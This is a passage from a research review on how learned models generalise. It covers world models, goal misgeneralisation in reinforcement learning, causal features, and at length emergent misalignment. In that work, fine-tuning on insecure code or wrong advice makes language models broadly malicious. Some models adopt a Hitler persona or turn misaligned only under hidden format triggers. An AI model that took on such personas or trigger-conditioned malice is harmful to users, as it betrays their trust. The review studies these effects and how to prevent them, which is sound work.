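| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

LSTMs and Mamba-2 process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, whereas a transformer can use the whole earlier sequence directly. Pretraining helped the step-by-step networks more than the transformer on the walker task. On Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer's first score and lowered its second.

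The second score fell partly because the models treated different boards as equivalent if they allowed the same next moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. A model fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. The walker task shows why this might happen. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow a step in either direction, so a model can predict the legal next moves without telling these positions apart.

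Pretraining had still taught the transformer something useful about the board, even though it did not treat the whole board as the state when the labels were arbitrary. In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict which colour had more tiles. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without pretraining.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit model had failed to learn forces and changed three of its inductive biases.

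The first concerns space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Because the tokens start with random representations, neighbouring bins are as unrelated at first as distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. In the finished model, a linear read-out of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only about 0.86 (1 would be perfect). On a simpler task, Liu and colleagues found that the error of this read-out followed

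1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality. Their solution was to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That made small errors build up when the model predicted many steps ahead, so the second change was to add noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to handle slightly wrong inputs.

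The third change limited how many past positions the model could use. The table shows how well a linear read-out could recover two kinds of quantity from the model's internal activity.

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer represented the ellipse very precisely, as Kepler would have, when it was given a long history of positions, but it represented the force when it was given only two. The change from one representation to the other was gradual.

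Whether this counts as discovering Newton's law depends on how much the third change gives away. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's equation says roughly that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration,

and the acceleration is the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms just continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model that sees exactly two positions can get those terms by simple arithmetic, so almost all it has left to learn is the pull of gravity. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation has this form. They did not tell the model how gravity weakens with distance, so it still had something to find, but they had already told it where to look.

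The choice also suits their data especially well, because all their simulated suns pull equally hard. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the suns differ in mass by up to a factor of ten. Two positions are enough to work out how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun pulls on it, so a model restricted to two positions could not reliably predict Vafa and colleagues' orbits. The other two changes are much more general, and with a long context they led to ellipses.

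A developer choosing by accuracy would not have picked the Newtonian model either, because models with longer contexts made better predictions. Ellipses and forces both describe undisturbed orbits correctly, so the training data do not decide between them. The difference would matter if, for example, a passing star knocked a planet into a new orbit. An ellipse fitted to all 100 past positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a calculation from the last two positions would soon be right again. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to generalise better in such cases, but they did not test this. Because they relied on linear read-outs and did not repeat the fine-tuning probe, they showed that their model represents forces but not that it would use them in a new task.

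### What video models match

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models of up to 456 million parameters on simulated videos of simple moving shapes. Each model received the first few frames and generated the rest.

For a ball moving at constant speed, the average velocity error was 0.012 on speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010, and 0.427 on those outside it. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

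The mistakes suggest that the models were copying similar training videos. In one case, the training videos showed only fast balls, some moving left and some right, so the model had no slow examples to match. Given a slow ball, the model might make it turn round after the first frames. No training video showed a ball reversing, but a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving left than one might expect.

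Kang and colleagues then looked at which attributes the models matched when a new case resembled different training videos in different ways. If the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, a red square could turn into a red ball. The model kept the colour and changed the shape to the one that had gone with it. Comparing attributes in pairs gave the order

colour > size > velocity > shape.

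Scimeca and colleagues found the same order of preference among colour, size and shape in image classifiers, even though those networks learned to assign labels and the video models learned to produce whole videos.

The models did much better at combining familiar objects. In another simulator, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. As the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60, and from 600,000 videos to 6 million, the share of physically implausible videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. Variety therefore helped the models recombine things they had seen, but more data of the same kind did not help them generalise to speeds and sizes outside the training range.

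*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found similar results when it tested diffusion models, the type that Kang and colleagues used, on the size, position, rotation and number of objects. The models generalised only slightly beyond the training range. For rotation, accuracy outside that range varied widely between random seeds, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

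*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measured whether videos from eight generators obeyed physical relationships in 40 tasks, and the best generator scored 57.76 out of 100. A survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects usually falling, but do not enforce the laws themselves. Researchers cannot tell from a low score which rule a generator follows instead. To find out, they need to control the training data, as Kang and colleagues did.

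### Whether pretraining changes the preference

An early experiment found that a language model's preferences change with the amount of pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

They fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and sentences in the second class had neither. A model could learn to classify sentences by the grammar or by the word, so the test sentences had one feature without the other. Other tasks used other surface features, such as capital letters, word order or sentence length.

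Before this, the team tested whether the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that fitted the training data. Most could, even after little pretraining. But when a surface feature fitted equally well, only the public model often chose the grammatical rule, and even it often chose the surface feature instead.

The team also added a few training examples in which only the grammatical rule gave the right label. The table shows what share of the training set these examples had to make up before the model began to favour the grammatical rule.

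| Words of pretraining | Share of deciding examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often none |

The models learned to represent grammar long before they came to prefer it. This fits the view that models often represent the right features without using them, and more pretraining can change which features they use. The preference still depended on the competing feature. Most models ignored sentence length even when no training examples separated it from grammar, but they strongly preferred capital letters to grammar. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the public model had learned from a wider range of sources, including news and web pages.

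Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the data under tighter control. Their task has two rules: ABA continues "fig oak fig, elm ash" with "elm", and ABB continues "fig oak oak, elm ash" with "ash". A model can identify the rule by checking whether the third word matches the first or the second.

Li and Webb then added a shortcut. In the most extreme version, half the words appeared only in the A role during training and the other half only in the B role. A model could identify the rule by remembering which group the third word belonged to, without comparing it with anything. At test time they swapped the groups, so this shortcut gave the wrong rule.

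With a vocabulary of 100 words, models trained this way did well on ordinary test examples but failed after the swap. With 10,000 words they did well on both, even though the word groups had fully predicted the roles in training. Plain feed-forward networks behaved the same way as transformers, so the result did not depend on the transformer's design.

A likely explanation is that the shortcut requires more information as the number of words grows. Remembering which of two groups each word belongs to takes about 100 bits for 100 words and 10,000 bits for 10,000 words, while the rule for comparing words stays the same. Yang and colleagues' list of strings also grew with the data, while the general rule did not. This is good evidence for the optimists' compression argument, because the training data fitted both rules perfectly and the models still learned the general one. However, the argument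 works only for shortcuts that require more information as the data become more varied, which excludes a shortcut such as a single red pixel, since it would take the same number of bits for a million photos as for a hundred.

A larger model can reach high accuracy before it represents the rule. Li and Webb tested whether a model had an internal variable for the rule by changing its activity from the average for one rule to the average for the other and counting how often its answer switched. With a vocabulary of 50 words and no built-in shortcut, a model with 86 million parameters reached 95% accuracy before this intervention had any effect, and developed the variable only after much more training. When a model with 0.5 million parameters reached the same accuracy, the intervention already switched its answer 96% of the time. The larger model apparently had enough capacity for a statistical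 solution that the smaller one could not fit.

In a second task, models had to remember which attribute went with which name, as in "Alice friendly, Bob tall". Restricting each word to one role reduced the success of a similar intervention from 100% to 44%, even with about 20,000 words, so a large vocabulary does not fully protect against this effect.

### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch on artificial data. The exceptions are the RoBERTa models, which learned from real text but are now old, and the video generators in the physics benchmark. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt.

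Each prompt described a planet orbiting a sun and listed 450 positions. For ten of them it also gave the size of the force, labelled only as an "outcome", and the model had to predict the rest. Within one solar system the masses are constant, so force times distance squared is the same at every position. Anyone who guessed that the outcome was gravity could calculate that product from one example and use it to find the other forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

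Newton's law surely appeared many times in these models' training data, so the test suggests that a model can learn a law and still fail to apply it to an unlabelled problem. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt never mentioned force. It is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would answer a clearer question, and even weaker evidence about later models.

The safest inference about frontier systems is that accurate prediction does not show which mechanism a model has learned, whatever the model's size. The small experiments cannot establish how often large models learn the wrong one.

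They do give some reason to expect frontier models to rely less on superficial features of language than RoBERTa did, since frontier models train on far more text, and the text is more varied. In ordinary writing, capital letters and the word "the" appear with every kind of grammar and meaning, so pretraining offers plenty of evidence that they rarely matter. But pretraining would not correct a model's reliance on regularities that hold throughout the training text.

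## How fine-tuned language models extend narrow training

Developers adapt a pretrained language model by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples of some behaviour. The examples nearly always leave open how the model should behave on other inputs. If every example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the data fit a model that gives harmful answers only to medical questions, but also one that gives harmful answers to everything. The two models would answer a question about investing differently, and the examples contain no such question.

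### The coin at the end of the level

An earlier form of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

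At test time, the team put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels to measure how often. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could account for the whole difference.

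This behaviour fits the rule "go right", but the agent could also have been heading for the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. It had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions, although both were trained on the same reward.

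In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It therefore favoured colour over shape, as Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers did.

When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. They kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region, even though the corner had already stopped predicting the cheese's location perfectly.

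### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with safety training, on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Their data set had 6,000 requests for help with Python. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and did not warn the user about it.

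Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another language model scores the answers.

Betley and co-workers used two control data sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the usual test. The second is more informative because its answers are the same as in the harmful set, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and co-workers suggested that the effect depended on whether the answers implied malicious intent.

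The headline rate for GPT-4o was 20%, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger replication in which models completed 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the security flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds. The table shows how far the average alignment score fell, on a scale from 0 to 10.

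| Model | Parameters | Fall with each seed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 and 2.29 | Second seed |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 and 2.06 | Second seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 and 1.00 | Second seed |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not listed | No |

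Larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting that training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the newer Qwen3.5-397B. But size matters less with other data. Turner, Soligo and co-workers used harmful medical, financial and sports advice instead of code, and Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that this line of work produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

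Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of correct advice did not. When the model trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

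### Why the broad rule wins

Soligo and co-workers got a model to learn the narrow rule by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. They found that the broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, because it needed a smaller change to the weights, and also more stable. Kaczér and colleagues recount that a model the penalty had kept narrow became broadly misaligned after a little further training without the penalty.

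A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let b be a weight that raises the tendency to give harmful answers to every request, and c a weight that does so only for medical requests and has half the effect per unit. The rise is then b + c/2 on medical requests and b on all others. Suppose fitting the training data requires a rise of 4 on medical requests.

| Solution | b | c | Size of change, √(b² + c²) | Rise on other requests |
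|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely narrow | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Purely broad | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

As in the earlier example with two features, gradient descent favours the stronger one, so b changes twice as fast as c. A penalty on b can keep the model at the narrow solution, but further training without it starts to raise b again. The outcome depends on the assumed strengths. If c counted twice as much as b instead of half as much, b would reach only 0.8. The explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why a general tendency to do harm would be so easy to strengthen.

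Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in what GPT-4o had learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The one they call the "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model also produced broad misalignment, though it supplied only a score for each answer and no harmful text to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training draws on something already present in the model.

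Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. When models were fine-tuned on human answers to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. But erosion cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training.

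Zhang and colleagues also searched for narrow solutions by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. No schedule made the model behave much better outside that domain at a similar or lower training loss. They tested only one model and one data set, but the result is consistent with the finding that ordinary training tends to produce the broad rule.

The timing of the misalignment is harder to explain. In the calculation above, the narrow and broad effects grow together, but Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long. In one of their runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40, when its alignment score had not yet fallen significantly. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided significant misalignment. Part of the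 difference may arise because a significance test can miss a small change in alignment. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. When they instead prompted a model to act evil, distance made no difference.

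They also changed the form of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned a question about favourite music into a request for a Python function that returns the answer. Presenting advice and opinions as code produced much less misalignment.

This is good evidence that the broad rule applies less strongly to prompts further from the training data, but weaker evidence about why. In the three sets of harmful advice, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which left more room for a malicious answer. This was not true for insecure code. A persona could also be easier to activate near the training data, so the distance effect alone does not rule out a persona-based explanation.

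Trained behaviours spread beyond their training domain in a fairly regular way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a trained behaviour inside and outside that domain. The results for five models fell on roughly the same straight line when plotted on a scale that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. Updating only the early layers could make the behaviour spread more than updating the whole model, so the choice of which weights to train is part of the inductive bias.

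### When the data contradict the broad rule

Fine-tuning can change a model's character broadly even without harmful examples. Later in 2025, Betley and co-workers described what they called weird generalisation. One of their data sets, which Dubiński and colleagues reuse, combines 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions, but none of the ordinary examples, ask for the answer in an unusual format.

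A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these data behaved normally unless a prompt asked for the unusual format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. The compression argument can explain this, because the model can learn one identity instead of 90 separate answers. Adopting that identity only when the format appears is also consistent with the ordinary examples, whereas always adopting it is not.

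Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. They ran the usual test twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned, usual test | Misaligned, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
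| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The harmless conversations contradicted the rule "be malicious" but were consistent with "be malicious when the prompt looks like code". The models learned something close to the second rule, which is still much broader than writing insecure code. A model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes behaved similarly. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

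Later training on harmless examples leaves a similar gap. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment from insecure code with about 200 such examples, on their own test. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and found that, with the Python-string instruction, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That rate is low, but a developer who ran only the usual test would have seen almost no misalignment.

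### Steering the choice during training

Some methods try to prevent the broad rule without adding examples of how the model should behave elsewhere. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and co-workers proposed in 2025, works on the model's internal activity:

1. Break the activity into directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder.
2. Have a person inspect them and pick out those that stand for unwanted concepts.
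3. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activity.
4. Use the finished model normally, without removing anything.

If h is the list of numbers that describes the activity and v is an unwanted direction of length 1, the third step replaces h with

h − (h · v)v.

Training then cannot reduce the loss by using that direction and has to fit the data another way. In the calculation above, this means blocking b, so that c alone has to fit the data. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut misalignment roughly tenfold in two models of 24 and 32 billion parameters, with a better trade-off against task performance than early stopping. The method requires a sparse autoencoder for each model, access to the model's weights and a person's time to interpret the features.

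Researchers may also have to find the directions separately for each data set. When Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

Inoculation prompting changes only the training text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to every training example, fine-tune as usual, and leave the instruction out at test time. In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

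For insecure code, the inoculation instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Tan and colleagues found that the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, the narrow behaviour in the training data.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the harmful answers less surprising, so training has less to change. If the instruction alone supplies 3 of the 4 units required in the calculation above, training has to add only 1, and b rises to 0.8 instead of 3.2, ignoring anything the model learns about the instruction itself. An instruction with similar wording that did not mention errors in the code had no protective effect, which supports this explanation. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions of this kind often fail to produce the trait in a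 model before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refuses. The explanation may therefore be incomplete.

Inoculation is easy to apply, but it has drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues found that it worked less well in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. It also weakened the narrow behaviour, contrary to Tan and colleagues' result. In reinforcement learning, adding an evil trait during training could stop the model from learning the task at all. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in harmless answers that were much less probable under misaligned models than under the aligned model. Since mixing can leave hidden triggers, a model trained this way also needs tests that resemble its training data.

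Inoculation can also leave triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was near 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

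*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why odd prompts can revive a behaviour learned in training. In Qwen2.5 models, prompts revived a behaviour most strongly when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of wording predicted the revival less well. This is a correlation, so it does not establish that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

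Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time with the exact instruction restored if it had learned from another model's text, and 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own.

### General rules and intended rules

These experiments give good evidence that fine-tuned models often prefer a general rule to a list of special cases. Here that preference favours the wrong rule, although it is the one optimists hope for. "Give harmful answers" depends on fewer features than "give harmful answers about medicine and helpful ones about everything else", so a learner that minimises the number of features would learn the more dangerous rule. Like "grue", the narrow rule includes an awkward condition that the training examples never test.

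Pretraining also affects what counts as general, because it makes some behaviours easier to express than others. A model that already represents malicious characters can adopt one with a small change to its weights. In CoinRun, by contrast, "go right" and "get the coin" both apply to every level, so neither is more general. The agent learned the apparently easier one.

The examples alone also don't determine how far a rule should extend. Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers to maths questions, and it then used Spanish elsewhere. The same data could have come from a company that wants a Spanish-speaking assistant or from one that wants Spanish only in its maths lessons, and only the first would be pleased with the result.

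A model's earlier fine-tuning also affects how broadly it extends narrow training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned a model without a system prompt, then fine-tuned it on another task under a specific prompt. The first round made the behaviour learned in the second spread more widely to other prompts. Two developers could therefore use the same examples and training procedure but get rules of different breadth if their models had been fine-tuned differently beforehand.

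## Whether causal features are the ones that transfer

A developer can restrict which features a learner uses instead of relying on it to pick the right rule. Advocates of invariance would allow only causes of the label, because the process that turns causes into labels should work the same way in a new hospital or another country. This restriction is provably the safest choice under certain conditions, but it doesn't necessarily give the best predictions where people actually use models, and it didn't in a large test on real data.

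### The best worst case

Suppose that Y depends linearly on its causes, and that a new environment may change any of the inputs by any amount. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state the known result for this case as

b_causal = the b that minimises the maximum over F of E_F[(Y − Xb)²],

where X is the list of inputs, b the list of weights, and F ranges over every distribution that such changes can produce. The causal rule's error comes only from whatever else influences Y, so it stays the same however far the inputs move. Any other rule gives some input a weight that differs from its causal effect, and a large enough shift in that input makes the error as large as one likes.

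The result concerns the worst case and covers only changes to the inputs. The way Y arises and the distribution of any unmeasured cause must stay the same.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues show with a small example how much the size of the shift matters:

A = +1 or −1, equally often
X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. X could be the fertiliser a farm uses, Y its harvest, and H the quality of its soil, which nobody recorded. A is a policy that subsidises fertiliser in half the regions and taxes it in the other half. One more unit of fertiliser raises the harvest by 1, so the causal weight is 1. Ordinary regression gives 1.67 because farms with good soil use more fertiliser, so the estimate includes part of the soil's effect on the harvest.

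Now suppose that the policy in a new region shifts fertiliser use by t. A rule with weight b has an average squared error there of

(b − 1)²t² + (3 − b)² + (b − 1)² + 1.

| Rule | b | t = 0 | t = 1 (as in training) | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Causal | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

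The causal rule beats ordinary regression only when the shift is more than twice as large as any in training.

Anchor regression, the method in the middle row, looks for a compromise. It splits each prediction error into the part that one could predict from A (here, the average error under each policy) and the rest. It then minimises

average of (rest)² + γ · average of (part predictable from A)².

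With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises errors that correlate with the policy, and in the example the best weight is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls towards 1 as γ grows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the method minimises the worst-case error over shifts of the kind seen in training, up to √γ times as large. Ordinary regression therefore protects best against shifts no larger than those in training, while the causal rule protects best when shifts can be any size.

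If the hidden variable shifts instead, so that the new region has a neutral policy but its soil is better by t, the causal rule's error is 5 + 4t² and that of ordinary regression is 3.2 + 1.8t². The causal rule is now worse at every value of t, because it does not use fertiliser as a clue to the soil. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same in a similar example, and conclude that causal effects do not protect against arbitrary changes.

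### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 classification tasks about people's health, work, education, benefits and voting. Using published research and a doctor's advice on what affects each outcome, they sorted the columns of each data set into overlapping sets:

- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue.
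- The arguably causal set contains all of these, along with features that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- A feature is anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

For a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

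| Task | Environment held back for testing | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| Voting | The US South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight people | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned them only on data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common label.

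The gap between the best and worst accuracy in the new environment varied a lot by task. For diabetes, accuracy ranged only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, even counting a model that gives everyone the same answer. For income, it ranged from about 60% to 80%.

In seven tasks, models using all the features lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment than models using only causal features. The causal models had the smaller drop only when predicting death in hospital, and they achieved it by predicting the more common label. In the five tasks where Nastl and Hardt had identified effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features always improved accuracy in the new environment.

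The causal lists are very short, though, which makes the headline comparison less informative. For income, the list consists of age, gender, race and place of birth. It leaves out education, occupation and hours worked because income can also affect them. Earnings are hard to predict in any region without knowing a person's job, and the argument from the theorem to new environments assumes that the list includes every direct cause. The arguably causal set comes closer to meeting that condition. Models trained on all the features still did at least as well as models trained on this set, within the margin of error, but in 15 tasks the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable between the two.

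Nastl and Hardt checked whether the way they sorted the features mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for most tasks. Almost none of these feature sets beat using all the features. The exception was in a task about predicting whether a student will solve a problem in an online learning tool. Dropping the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding, improved predictions for new schools, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

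A model that receives all the features need not use them all, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Aaronson and colleagues' census experiment, where a classifier with 702 columns did much worse in Texas than one with 102. Nastl and Hardt tuned their models, many of which can ignore unhelpful columns, whereas Aaronson and colleagues deliberately loosened the penalty that kept columns out.

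### Hidden causes that shift

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute such results to hidden confounding, in which an unmeasured variable influences both the inputs and the label, and its distribution differs between environments. Soil quality and the weather that linked shorts to ice cream were two examples.

The effect can be strong enough to reverse a relation. Suppose that doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, and that

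recovery = 10 + dose − 2 × severity.

Suppose the data do not include severity, which is the same for every patient in a hospital. In three hospitals, severity is 0, 3 and 6, and the average doses are 1, 4 and 7. Average recovery is then 11, 8 and 5. Within each hospital, a higher dose goes with better recovery, but across the pooled data it goes with worse recovery, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. If doses within each hospital have a variance of 1, the pooled regression has a slope of −0.71.

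Suppose a fourth hospital has a severity of 9 and an average dose of 10. A line with the causal slope of 1 also needs an intercept, so we make it pass through the training averages, as the pooled line does.

| Patient in the fourth hospital | True recovery | Pooled line | Causal slope | Dose and hospital's average dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 9 | 1 | 4.4 | 13 | 1 |
| Dose 11 | 3 | 3.0 | 15 | 3 |

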